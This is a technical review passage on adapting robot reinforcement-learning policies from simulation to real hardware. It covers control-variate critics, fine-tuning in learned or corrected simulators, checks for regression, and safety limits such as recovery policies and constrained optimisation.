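Here b(s, a) is the average gradient for a state-action pair under the real dynamics, and b̃(s, a) is the average under the simulated dynamics. The first term arises because a small dataset contains some pairs too often and others too rarely, and the simulator can correct for this. The second term, σ_T², comes from randomness in the real next state. If the same push sometimes makes the foot slip and sometimes doesn't, a separate simulated push carries no information about whether the foot slipped in the real one.

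Suppose Var[b] = 8, σ_T² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. The variance then falls from 10 to 0.19 × 8 + 2 = 3.52, a reduction of 65%. If Var[b] = 2 and σ_T² = 8 instead, it falls only to 0.19 × 2 + 8 = 8.38, a reduction of 16%. Standard MuJoCo tasks have deterministic transitions, so the experiments largely avoid this noise. The method may help less on a real robot, because its feet slip and its sensors are imperfect.

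### PAR and VGDF

Hemo and colleagues compare CV-Qmix with regular mixing, with training on real data only, and with two earlier algorithms that try to limit the harm from simulated transitions.

*Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces PAR, which penalizes simulated transitions that look unrealistic. PAR trains two encoders on real data only, so that the encoding of a state and action predicts the encoding of the next state. It then lowers the reward of each simulated transition by β times the squared prediction error, and trains SAC on both the real and simulated data.

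However, the critic's target still contains the value of the simulated next state. In the hind-leg example, the penalty would have to be exactly 19.8 to correct the target. If the simulator instead underestimated the next state's value, any penalty would make the error worse. PAR's theory also assumes a one-to-one correspondence between state-action pairs and encodings, which *DADiff* (2026) argues may not hold in random environments.

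VGDF, introduced in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), filters the simulated data instead. It trains several models of the real dynamics on the real data. For each simulated state and action, these models predict possible real next states, and the critic estimates the value of each. VGDF compares these values with the value of the simulated next state and keeps the 25% of simulated transitions for which they agree best. It can therefore keep a transition in which a robot's foot lands a centimetre off, if the robot is just as well placed to continue.

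Xu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a maze whose layout differs between the two environments. An older method, DARC, penalized every transition that was unlikely in the target environment. This made its agent too pessimistic about a few crucial moves, and it never left the first room, while the VGDF agent reached the goal. But VGDF always keeps 25% of the simulated data, even when the simulator is very bad or good enough that more of the data would be useful.

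PAR and VGDF are reasonable options, but neither is clearly the best. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested many such algorithms on a common benchmark and found that none was best across all the changes in dynamics.

### Fine-tuning on Ant and Walker2D

In the main experiment, Hemo and colleagues pre-trained policies with SAC in one version of MuJoCo and fine-tuned them in another, using the small, medium and large changes in physics listed earlier. They ran five random seeds per method, published the returns as curves and compared them in words.

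At the small and medium levels, regular mixing and the more complicated algorithms all did about equally well on both robots. At the large level on Walker2D, regular mixing and PAR got worse, while CV-Qmix and VGDF did best. At the large level on Ant, CV-Qmix clearly outperformed every other method. PAR's results stayed close to those of regular mixing, as one would expect if its penalty leaves most of the bias in place.

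However, the control variate is unlikely to explain the Ant result. If the real and simulated errors vary by similar amounts, the average λ of 0.08 in those runs implies a correlation of about 0.08 and a variance reduction of less than 1%. CV-Qmix must have had some other advantage over training on real data alone, possibly more frequent critic updates. In the published settings, all the methods that used simulated data made five critic updates per real step, while the real-only baseline made one. CV-Qmix also trained its policy partly on simulated states.

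The comparison with the other algorithms that use simulated data is fairer, because they made as many updates as CV-Qmix, but it still isn't entirely even. On Walker2D, CV-Qmix's updates started after 25,000 steps, while those of regular mixing, PAR and VGDF started after only 5,000. If the pre-trained policy collected the data before the first update, CV-Qmix had a much longer warm start. On Ant, updates started after 5,000 steps for all the methods.

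A separate robustness experiment on the same two robots, again with five seeds, limited every method to one policy update per real step. When the simulator was accurate, CV-Qmix and regular mixing both beat training on real data alone. As the simulator got worse, regular mixing fell behind the real-only baseline, while CV-Qmix performed about as well as the baseline.

It is also unclear whether a bad simulator requires an algorithm this complicated. Regular mixing kept α at 0.5 throughout the fine-tuning runs. The schedule from As and colleagues would also remove the bias by the end, but Hemo and colleagues didn't test it.

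### Policy evaluation and offline training

The clearest evidence for the control variate comes from estimating the values of a fixed policy, since changes in the policy can't affect the comparison. On Humanoid, with ten seeds, CV-Qmix had a lower error than the real-only critic for every amount of real data. Regular mixing was best with the least real data, but CV-Qmix overtook it at about 2,000 real samples and kept improving. With α = 0.8, regular mixing helped when real data were scarce, but as real data increased, its error levelled off above that of the real-only critic. With α = 0.2, it did about as well as the real-only critic. The best fixed λ for CV-Qmix was 0.8, and choosing λ automatically worked nearly as well.

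A simulator can therefore be useful even if nobody trains on its data. *Sim2Val* uses paired simulated and real observations in the same way, to estimate a robot's real-world performance with fewer real tests.

Hemo and colleagues also tested offline training on fixed datasets, using CQL and ten seeds. They used 2,000 real and 100,000 simulated transitions for Hopper, and 20,000 real and one million simulated transitions for the puck-striking arm. CV-Qmix outperformed both regular mixing and training on real data alone on both tasks. Its results also varied less on Hopper, which is useful in offline training because researchers can't test checkpoints on the robot to decide when to stop.

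*Simulation-Aided Offline Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, a student-style project page from the same university, Technion, reports a similar result on Hopper with 1,500 real transitions and ten runs. It also explains that the same policy has to generate the real and the simulated data, because otherwise the classifier may detect the difference between the policies instead of the difference in dynamics. A company with years of robot logs from unknown or human controllers therefore couldn't use this method just by adding a simulator.

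### Resetting the simulator to a real state

All these experiments took place in simulation, where the algorithm can read the target environment's exact state and copy it into the simulator. In MuJoCo, this state consists of joint positions and velocities, which the policy already observes.

A real robot often can't measure everything the simulator needs, such as the pelvis velocity of Khor and Weng's humanoid. Similarly, a camera can't measure a cube's exact position or how firmly a robot arm is gripping it. Memory foam is even harder to represent, because its shape depends on where the robot has just stepped, and a simulator with a rigid floor has no variable for that shape.

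Hemo and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate the missing parts of the state and resetting the simulator to that estimate. But systematic errors in the estimate would undermine the method's main advantage. If the network always underestimated the robot's speed, the simulator would predict the outcomes of slower movements than those in the real data, and the two simulated terms in the loss would no longer cancel on average. This would bias the critic again, and the bias would grow with λ. Because an accurate simulator gets a large λ, poor sensors could do the most harm when the simulator is most useful.

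## Fine-tuning inside a corrected or learned simulator

CV-Qmix corrects for the simulator's errors in the critic's loss, but leaves the simulator as inaccurate as before. Engineers can instead repair the simulator, or replace it with a learned model, and let the policy practise there. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the pre-trained policy in the target environment and record a few minutes of data.
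2. Use the data to correct the simulator or to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Fine-tune the policy in the corrected simulator or the learned model.
4. Run the new policy on the robot, and repeat if necessary.

Simulation Distillation also updates a dynamics model with real data, but uses that model to plan every action while the robot moves. The methods below use the model to train an ordinary policy, so the robot doesn't need a planner.

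Most of the trial and error then happens off the robot. PPO needs too much data for most real robots, but it is practical in a simulator, where the amount of data is limited only by computing time. However, fine-tuning now improves the policy's performance in the simulator, which may differ from its performance on the real robot.

### How policies exploit a model's errors

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where the model predicts a higher return for one policy than for another, but the other is better in reality. Random errors are enough to cause this. Suppose that 1,000 candidate gaits all earn a return of 50 on the real floor, and that the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The gait with the highest estimate will typically score about 66 in the model and still earn 50 on the floor. If the original gait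 earns 55 on the floor, fine-tuning will probably replace it with a worse one.

In practice the errors are usually larger in states that the recorded data don't cover, and training can push the policy into those states because some of them score well in the model. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) studied learned simulators of the quadruped ANYmal D. The policies that failed went 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the simulator's training data than a successful published policy did. More accurate simulators produced worse policies. The paper can't fully explain this, but one likely reason is that it measured accuracy only along recorded movements, not in the states the failing policies reached.

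*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) trains the simulator against an adversarial policy that looks for the simulator's largest errors. In the paper's experiments, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for choosing a policy.

A more common defence is to train several predictors and lower the reward wherever they disagree, since disagreement suggests a lack of data. The size of the penalty matters. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), policies trained with a penalty weight of 0.5 or less earned high rewards in the model but failed catastrophically under the real dynamics, while a weight of 1 worked.

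### LIFT: exploring only in the model

SAC normally explores by making the robot's actions partly random. This is risky for a humanoid robot, which has small feet and often stands on only one. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces LIFT, in which the robot always carries out the policy's average action and random variations happen only in a learned world model.

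Data collected this way contain only one action for each state the robot visits. They can't show whether a stronger push from the ankle would have worked better, so the world model has to predict it. To make such predictions more reliable, Huang and colleagues build known physics into the model:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) = τ_motor + τ_net(s, a)

Engineers can calculate the inertia, motion and gravity terms on the left from the robot's shape and masses. A neural network supplies τ_net, the torques from ground contact and losses such as joint friction. It also estimates how uncertain the predicted next state is. If the policy doubles an ankle torque for the first time, the network may get the contact forces wrong, but the rest of the equation still applies.

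Pre-training takes place in MuJoCo Playground. SAC trains the policy there in under an hour on one graphics card, and the world model then learns from the transitions that SAC logged. Fine-tuning repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy's average actions in the target environment for up to 1,000 steps (20 seconds) and store the transitions.
2. Update the world model. It predicts four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next, so that training also penalizes errors that build up.
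3. Start from stored states and let the randomized policy act in the world model for up to 20 steps (0.4 seconds). Stop early if the predicted robot falls over or moves implausibly fast.
4. Update the policy and critic with SAC. In the published settings, 6% of the training data come from the target environment and the rest from the world model.

Short rollouts from stored states limit how far the policy can stray from the data. A fixed formula computes the reward from the predicted state, so the policy has no learned reward to exploit.

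### From MuJoCo Playground to Brax

In the main experiment, a simulated Booster T1 humanoid moved from MuJoCo Playground to Brax, which computes contacts differently. Pre-training covered forward speeds up to 1 metre per second, but the target speeds in Brax went up to 1.5. With LIFT, the robot learned to walk steadily at close to the target speed in every task within 40,000 steps, or about 13 minutes of motion. Huang and colleagues averaged the results over eight seeds.

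The competing methods all failed. FastTD3, a version of TD3 for massively parallel simulation, oscillated strongly and then collapsed. SAC without a world model diverged quickly. PPO regressed most clearly, as its policy started reasonably well, gradually got worse and then collapsed.

However, the ban on random actions put PPO at a severe disadvantage. For a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, PPO shifts μ in proportion to

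advantage × (a − μ) / σ²

If the robot always takes the average action, a equals μ and the shift is zero, so the data don't show how to improve the action. μ can then change only through side effects, such as when PPO adjusts σ and the same network also produces μ. The experiment therefore shows that PPO can't learn much from noise-free data without a model, but PPO may do better with its usual exploration. Huang and colleagues also didn't test SAC with the slow policy updates that had stabilized it for As and colleagues.

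The world model had an advantage it wouldn't have on a real robot, because Huang and colleagues built it from the rigid-body equations of Brax, which was also the target environment. M, C and G were therefore almost exactly right, and the network only had to learn the remaining torques. Lacking this advantage may help explain why MBPO, an older method they tested with a model made entirely of neural networks, performed poorly. When the policy tried unfamiliar actions, that model predicted impossible body heights, the critic's errors grew sharply, and the returns stayed near zero.

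LIFT still succeeded without a pre-trained world model, but it learned more slowly. When neither the policy nor the world model was pre-trained, the robot mostly learned to stand still.

### LIFT on a real humanoid

For a test on a real T1, Huang and colleagues pre-trained a policy without most of the usual penalties on energy use. It walked well in Brax but failed on the robot. After 80 to 590 seconds of real data, the robot stood more upright and walked more smoothly. Over three seeds, its return increased and it stayed closer to its target speed of 0.6 metres per second.

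The experiment shows that LIFT can repair a weak policy with very little data, but not whether it can improve a good policy without making it worse. The team had a good policy, which walked on grass, mud and slopes without fine-tuning, but didn't fine-tune it on the robot.

Collecting these few minutes of data took several hours. Each round provided at most eight seconds of motion, so 590 seconds took at least 74 rounds, and after each round the robot had to wait while the computer updated the model and the policy. The team also needed a motion-capture system because the world model uses the body's height, which the robot can't measure. When they left height out, the model's rollouts became unstable.

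The policy can still make the robot fall when no noise is added to its actions. Huang and colleagues therefore stopped an episode when the robot exceeded fixed limits, and a human operator could also stop it remotely. They don't report how often either happened, so it is unclear how much safer their way of collecting data was.

### Adapting a learned model of a two-legged robot

LIFT assumes that the rigid-body equations are right. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a neural network to predict the robot's whole next state. The robot, the TRON 1, weighs about 19 kilograms and walks on two legs that end in points instead of feet. It had to carry 15 kilograms or walk on an oily surface, after pre-training with loads of at most 3 kilograms and friction coefficients of at least 0.4.

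The method has four phases:

1. Pre-train the policy and the dynamics model together in simulation. One branch of the model predicts what the robot's own sensors will measure. A second branch predicts quantities that only the simulator provides, such as the body's speed and the forces on the feet.
2. Run 20 different policies in the target environment and record about 30 minutes of data.
3. Fine-tune the first branch on these data. The second branch stays frozen because the robot can't measure the quantities it predicts.
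4. Freeze the whole model and fine-tune the policy in it with PPO. The second branch's predictions are needed to calculate the reward.

The robot collects data only once, so PPO can't correct the model's mistakes by trying new actions on the real floor.

Dai and colleagues divide the model's error into two parts. Let T_sim be the average dynamics in pre-training, T_target the target dynamics, f the pre-trained model and f′ the adapted model. The triangle inequality gives

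‖f′ − T_target‖ ≤ ‖f − T_sim‖ + ‖(f′ − f) − (T_target − T_sim)‖

The first term on the right is the pre-training error. The second is the shift error, which is the difference between how much the model changed and how much the dynamics changed.

Suppose that a push with one leg moves the robot 10 centimetres in the simulator and 4 on oil. The pre-trained model predicts 9 centimetres, so the pre-training error is 1. If the adapted model predicts 5, its prediction has fallen by 4 while the true distance has fallen by 6, so the shift error is 2. The bound on the total error is therefore 3, but the actual error is only 1 centimetre because the two errors partly cancel.

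The decomposition explains why adaptation can fail even if pre-training went well, but it doesn't show that the adapted model is accurate. Dai and colleagues define the error at the state and action where it is largest, and 30 minutes of data can't cover every state and action. Where data are missing, the size of the shift error depends on how well the network generalizes.

### Why one policy's data aren't enough

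A good policy repeats nearly the same steps, so its data contain little information about what happens when the robot leans too far or puts a foot down late. The policy will try such variations during fine-tuning. In one test, a model trained on data from a single policy predicted that a new policy would walk steadily, but in the simulator the robot collapsed immediately.

Dai and colleagues then varied the number of policies that supplied the data while keeping the total at 40,000 transitions. They trained a model on each dataset, fine-tuned a policy in it and tested that policy in the original simulator. The normalized return was 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. Each of the 320 policies contributed only 125 transitions on average, so variety mattered more than the amount of data from any one policy.

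The extra policies came from earlier stages of pre-training, and some had moderate noise added to their actions. Dai and colleagues argue that the data need to cover only policies fairly similar to the original, because PPO makes small updates and they limit how many it makes. This is plausible, but they used only 20 policies in the target environments. The model there had already learned from a large amount of simulated data, so the earlier experiment doesn't show how many policies would be enough.

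### Results with a heavy load and on oil

Dai and colleagues first pre-trained policies in the simulator Isaac Sim and used MuJoCo as the target environment, with three training seeds. They compared their method with two randomized policies, RMA, and a policy trained in a simulator whose mass and friction they had fitted to the recorded data. Success means completing a ten-second walking command without failing.

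| Method | 15 kg load | Friction coefficient 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization, no adaptation | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization, no adaptation | 0% | 0% |
| RMA | 70% | 95% |
| Fitted mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning in the learned model | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained with wide randomization stayed stable by walking on its knees, but its scores are zero because Dai and colleagues counted only upright walking as success.

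Fitting the parameters worked well for the load but failed on the slippery floor, where it gave a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of 0.25. The two simulators compute contacts differently, which may have contributed to the error. The learned model does not have to represent the change as a single number.

In a simulated ablation study, the results of fine-tuning inside the model depended heavily on the penalty for disagreement between predictors and on rollout length. On the slippery floor, success was 94% with a moderate penalty, 78% with no penalty and 60% with a penalty ten times as large. Two-second rollouts also gave 94%, but 20-second rollouts reduced success to 13%, well below the 54% that the unadapted policy achieved in MuJoCo. That comparison is rough because the tests used different simulators and measures of success, but fine-tuning with such long rollouts may well have made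 the policy worse.

The best penalty weight for one learned simulator may not work for another. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* examined a published simulator whose predictors disagreed by 0.46 on average while a good policy walked. In new simulators trained from scratch, the disagreement was 1.08 to 2.04, and policies trained in them with the same penalty weight learned to end the episode instead of walking.

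On the real TRON 1, the original policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on oil. The adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. If adaptation made no difference, a result at least as good as the one with the load would happen by chance about one time in 42. The five successes on oil are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Dai and colleagues didn't test RMA on the real robot, although it had done nearly as well on the simulated slippery floor.

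They also don't say how often the robot fell during data collection. They expected the 20 policies to remain controllable, but the original policy later failed every trial under the same conditions.

### Fitting a simulator without aligned recordings

The simplest way to correct a simulator is to replay the real robot's recorded commands in it and adjust it until the simulated movements match the recorded ones. This is hard for a walking robot because a tiny difference in one footstep soon leads to a very different position. Engineers can reset the simulator to the recorded state every few steps, but they usually need motion capture to do this.

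Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, avoid the problem by ignoring the order of the measurements. Suppose a knee is at 10, 20 and 30 degrees at three moments in the simulator, and at 22, 12 and 32 degrees on the robot. The angles differ by 7.3 degrees on average when compared moment by moment. If the robot's angles are sorted into 12, 22 and 32, the average difference is only 2 degrees. The average difference after sorting is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. Dao and Fern calculate it for every joint's position, velocity and commanded action, then average over the joints. A search algorithm adjusts the simulator to minimize the result.

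Researchers tried three kinds of correction on a Unitree Go2. The first adjusts fixed parameters such as joint friction, the second adds a learned correction to the policy's actions, and the third adds a learned torque at each joint.

The best correction method depended on the simulator's error. In one simulated test, the target differed only in joint friction and armature, a measure of a motor's inertia. Fitting these parameters restored nearly all the lost performance, but learned corrections did not help because they were much harder to optimize. In another test, the target had a virtual spring on one rear knee, which no setting of friction and armature could imitate. Policies fine-tuned after fitting those parameters did far worse than the original policy. Learned corrections improved the policy, and with the Wasserstein distance it performed about as well as one fine-tuned directly in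 the target simulator.

The team then tied a real spring to the robot's leg and recorded 64 four-second runs, just over four minutes of data. When told to walk forward at one metre per second for four seconds, the original policy missed its endpoint by two metres in the direction of travel. After fine-tuning with a learned torque correction, it missed by 18 centimetres. The robot could also sidestep in a direction where it had previously failed, but when it sidestepped the other way, its heading error rose from 6 to 13 degrees.

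The method failed on Digit, a humanoid that fell whenever it tried to walk backwards and kept falling with the fine-tuned policies. The recordings contained no successful backward steps, so they couldn't show what a correct simulator should do. Adding the falls wouldn't help much, because robots fall in many ways, and the search could match the data by making the simulated robot fall for the wrong reason.

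### A ball rolling in a box

Sometimes the recorded data don't contain the cause of a movement. In *World Translation*, Yao, Chang and Chen (2026) mounted a box containing a loose ball on a Go2. The robot's sensors can't locate the ball, so the same posture and action can lead to different movements. A model given only the robot's past motion tends to predict an average of those movements.

Because the simulator tracks the ball's position, World Translation can run one simulated step and compress the outcome into a short code that captures the ball's effect. A second network translates this code into one typical of the real robot, and a decoder turns the result into a corrected next state. The algorithm sets the simulator to this state and continues. The translation network learns from separate simulated and real recordings, so the ball doesn't have to move the same way in both.

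With 20 minutes of real data, fine-tuning in the translated simulator reduced the robot's error in following turning commands from 0.25 to 0.18 radians per second. Stability hardly changed, and power consumption rose by 5%. Fine-tuning the same policy with domain randomization lowered power consumption but increased the tracking error, the main measure, to 0.33. Yao and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so it's hard to say how reliable these differences are.

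The method can't add physics that the simulator lacks entirely. If the simulated robot carried no ball, there would be no effect to translate.

### Data needs and behaviour outside the data

The four methods differ in how much of the simulator they replace, and in how they limit errors outside the recorded data:

| Method | What it corrects | Real data | Protection outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
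| LIFT | Contact and friction torques | 1–10 minutes, in many rounds | Built-in physics, short rollouts, early stopping |
| Dai and colleagues | The whole transition | About 30 minutes per condition | Varied data, a penalty for disagreement, limited rollouts |
| Dao and Fern | Parameters, actions or joint torques | About 4 minutes | The simulator's remaining physics |
| World Translation | The simulated next state | 20 minutes | The simulator's remaining physics |

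The methods that keep more of the known physics used less data. This makes sense because they have less to learn, but the robots and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

Learned corrections can fail even when they are built into a physics simulator. In Dao and Fern's tests, corrections fitted one step at a time produced unreliable outputs over longer runs, and fine-tuning with them made the policy worse. World Translation has a related weakness because it overwrites the robot's visible state but not the physics engine's hidden variables. In a simulated test with a rolling ball, its predictions were stable for 30 steps, but about 2% of rollouts were physically impossible after 50.

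Other methods limit the correction directly. *QuadVerse* (2026) learns a correction to the robot's actions from about ten minutes of data and caps its size during fine-tuning, which prevents extreme corrections in unfamiliar states. However, a cap may also prevent large corrections that the robot needs. *Contact-UAN* (2026) gives its correction network only local information about the joints, to reduce overfitting.

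### Testing for regression before redeployment

None of the four methods includes a test that could reject a new policy. LIFT redeploys the policy after every round, relying only on the stopping rules and an operator to limit damage. The other three teams compared the old and new policies on the robot, but they did this to evaluate their methods, not to decide whether to keep the new policy.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a robot system with such a check. The system runs the old and new versions of a skill for 30 fresh episodes each and adopts the new version only if its average reward is no more than 10% below the old one's. Without this check, deliberately introduced regressions reached deployment and reduced reward by 14.5% on average. But small losses can add up under this rule. If every update lost the full 10%, the robot would have only 35% of its original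 reward after ten updates.

The check would also be slow on a real robot. With LIFT's eight-second episodes, 60 test episodes take eight minutes, nearly as long as the largest dataset Huang and colleagues used for an entire fine-tuning process. Checking only every tenth policy would save time, but the robot would run the nine policies in between untested.

Testing a policy in the model it was trained in is easy but unreliable, because a policy that exploits the model's errors will pass. Testing in a second model, trained on separate recordings, would catch some of these policies, because its random errors would be different. A second model wouldn't have helped with Digit, because none of the recordings contained a successful backward step.

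## Safety limits during fine-tuning: a quadruped and a manipulator

Testing a policy before redeployment can keep a bad one off the robot, but the robot may already have fallen many times while collecting the data. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by confining random exploration to a learned model. Two other teams let the robot explore but limited the damage. Daneshmand and colleagues restricted how the policy's weights could change and used a backup controller to catch the robot when it was about to fall. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, capped the expected cost of a robot arm's mistakes.

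### What a rank-1 update can change

SLowRL, the method of Daneshmand and colleagues, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that came from language models. It freezes a layer's original weights W₀ and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

output = W₀x + (α/ρ) BAx

Here x is the layer's input, ρ is the rank of the correction, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. At rank 1, A and B contain 256 numbers each, so training adjusts 512 numbers, about 0.8% of the number of weights in the layer. At rank 8, it would adjust 4,096.

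A rank-1 adapter reduces the layer's 256 inputs to a single number, Ax, and adds B, scaled by that number, to the layer's output. The correction lies along the same direction in every state, so the policy has fewer ways to fit the noise in a few minutes of data. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the pre-trained policy.

A low-rank correction can still change the weights by a large amount, because the rank limits only the number of directions in which they can move. Suppose a layer commands a forward step in proportion to how far the body leans forward. A rank-1 correction can reverse the sign of that response, so the robot steps backward as it tips forward.

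Work on language models gives some support to both the hope and the worry. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on how far LoRA can move a policy, measured by KL divergence. The limit depends on the rank, but it is derived only for a simplified one-layer model. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) starts from the concern that LoRA fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safety training.

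### When the recovery policy takes over

SLowRL therefore combines the low rank with a filter that checks the robot's state at every step. If the filter predicts a violation, such as too much tilt, a recovery policy takes control and brings the robot back to a stable standing posture. Daneshmand and colleagues trained this policy in simulation with varied masses, friction and external forces, starting from many states. Because it only has to make the robot stand, the same recovery policy works for trotting and jumping.

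They don't specify when it hands control back, or how the transitions under its control enter PPO's training data. An earlier system, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, has explicit rules for both. On a real Unitree A1, its recovery controller takes over if

- the body's height leaves the range from 20 to 30 centimetres,
- the body rolls or pitches by more than about 15°,
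- the body moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second, or
- the roll angle changes faster than 0.5 radians per second.

The learning policy regains control only if a simplified physics model predicts that it would not trigger another takeover in the next few steps. In simulation, Yang and colleagues varied how far ahead the model predicted while a quadruped learned a narrow "catwalk" gait. Predicting 0.32 seconds ahead instead of not at all reduced falls during training from 551 to 204. But the recovery policy was in control for 194,198 steps instead of 106,280, and the final reward was slightly lower. The real robot lacked the computing power for these predictions, so its recovery policy kept control for one second instead.

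PPO's probability ratio isn't valid for actions that the recovery policy chose, which complicates storing the data. If those steps were discarded, the learning policy might get no training signal from a near-fall it had caused. Yang and colleagues store the action that the learning policy proposed with the state and reward that actually followed, and subtract 1 from the reward. In effect, they treat the recovery policy as part of the environment, and the learning policy gets more reward if it avoids takeovers.

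The proposed action has no effect while the recovery policy is in control, so those steps don't show which action would have been better, though they do help the critic recognize bad situations. When the A1 learned to balance on two legs, the recovery policy was active for about 82.5% of the steps at first and still for 67.5% at the end.

The real A1 never fell while it learned an efficient gait (45 minutes of data) and the catwalk (29 minutes). It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. Only the balancing policy was pre-trained in simulation, and fine-tuning raised the number of jumps it could make on two legs from two to as many as four.

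### Trotting and jumping with SLowRL

Daneshmand and colleagues first moved their policies from Isaac Sim to MuJoCo, which they ran in real time to match the time constraints of learning on a robot. SLowRL took 38% less time than full fine-tuning to regain the Isaac Sim return for trotting, and 55% less for jumping. The 46.5% reduction in the paper's abstract is the average of the two.

They also compared ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8. After 75 minutes, the rank-1 policy matched the pre-trained policy's best return. Higher ranks learned more slowly, and some hadn't caught up by then. The higher ranks still didn't overtake rank 1 when the team ran every version for 230 minutes, so the result doesn't depend on stopping the comparison when rank 1 succeeded. All ranks used the same settings, so a different learning rate might have suited the higher ones better.

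The published results on the real Unitree Go2 cover only jumping. After an hour, SLowRL's mean reward had risen from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the same recovery policy had levelled off near −15. The timing of the feet's contacts with the ground also became 9% more consistent. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that rank 1 is enough to recover pre-trained performance in the real world. The MuJoCo experiments support this, but the higher reward doesn't by itself show that the real robot jumped as well as it had in simulation.

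### Low rank or recovery policy?

The average numbers of falls and other failures per training run help to separate the two parts of SLowRL:

| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full fine-tuning with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 fine-tuning with recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

For jumping, the paper's text gives 27 where its table gives 17.5. By the table's figures, the recovery policy alone prevented about half the failures in trotting and three quarters in jumping. Switching to rank 1 then eliminated all the remaining failures in trotting and 89% of those in jumping.

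The comparison lacks a fourth version with rank 1 but no recovery policy. That version would show whether the low rank alone can prevent falls. If it can, the recovery policy may rarely have had to act in the SLowRL runs.

The different learning rates make it harder to attribute the adapters' fewer falls to the low rank itself. Daneshmand and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate for the fastest learning, which gave 0.01 for the adapters and 0.001 for full fine-tuning. This allows a fair comparison of speed but not of falls, because full fine-tuning might have caused fewer falls at a lower learning rate. Earlier, As and colleagues had stabilized a different algorithm by making its policy change more slowly, without restricting the rank.

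The gain in speed probably didn't come from the recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues report that full fine-tuning learned at nearly the same pace with and without it, even though it prevented many failures. They nevertheless attribute the gain to the time saved by avoiding falls and restarts.

Another ablation tested whether the critic also has to adapt. When only the policy had adapters and the critic was frozen, training failed to converge to a good gait, and the critic's final loss was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when both adapted. This agrees with As and colleagues' finding that a critic from simulation can become inaccurate on a real robot. It is in some tension with SGFT's success on a real arm with frozen simulated values. PPO usually builds its advantages from the same expression as SGFT's shaped reward, r + γV(s′) − V(s). The frozen values may have been less useful for a quadruped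 in MuJoCo than for an arm hammering in a nail.

### A limit on expected cost

SLowRL has no explicit limit on how many failures are acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one. Besides the reward, every step has a cost c(s, a), and the policy has to solve

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

where b is the cost limit. One could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, but someone would then have to decide how much reward a collision is worth. With a constraint, they decide how much cost to tolerate.

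Josifovski and colleagues use PCRPO, an existing algorithm that chooses each policy update by the current cost:

1. If the cost is well above the limit, lower the cost and ignore the reward.
2. If it is well below the limit, raise the reward and ignore the cost.
3. If it is close to the limit, combine the two directions.

In the third case, the directions may conflict. Suppose the policy has two weights, the reward rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the cost falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). A step in either direction makes the other objective worse. PCRPO removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). With equal weights, the update is (0.25, 0.75), and a small step in this direction raises the reward and lowers the cost.

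The team pre-trains the policy with PCRPO across a wide range of randomized simulations, then estimates which weights matter most across that range before transfer. On the real arm, they continue training with PCRPO and add elastic weight consolidation to protect those weights, leaving the reward and cost critics unconstrained.

### Adapting a robot arm to one target at a time

The main task used two joints of a KUKA arm, which had to reach a target and stay there. An episode lasted up to ten seconds but ended early if a joint reached a set limit. The policy learned four targets in simulation. Josifovski and colleagues then adapted it to one target after another, using 100 episodes, or at most 17 minutes of motion, per target. They reduced the cost limit to a tenth of its value in simulation to discourage risky exploration.

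They compared the unchanged policy with four ways of adapting it, using five seeds, both on the real arm and in a simulation that they had matched to it:

| Limits cost? | Protects important weights? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Slightly more reward, but the arm overshot and hit its joint limits |
| No | Yes | Same problem |
| Yes | No | Lower cost, but worse performance on the other targets |
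| Yes | Yes | Lower cost, and performance on the other targets largely preserved |

Compared with the unchanged policy, only the last method improved the sum of reward and cost across all four targets. It adapted more slowly after each change of target. The arm learned to approach targets more cautiously or to keep its distance from a target near a joint limit.

Protecting the old weights did not prevent violations. A policy can become unsafe even while staying fairly close to one that worked, so SLowRL may have the same problem.

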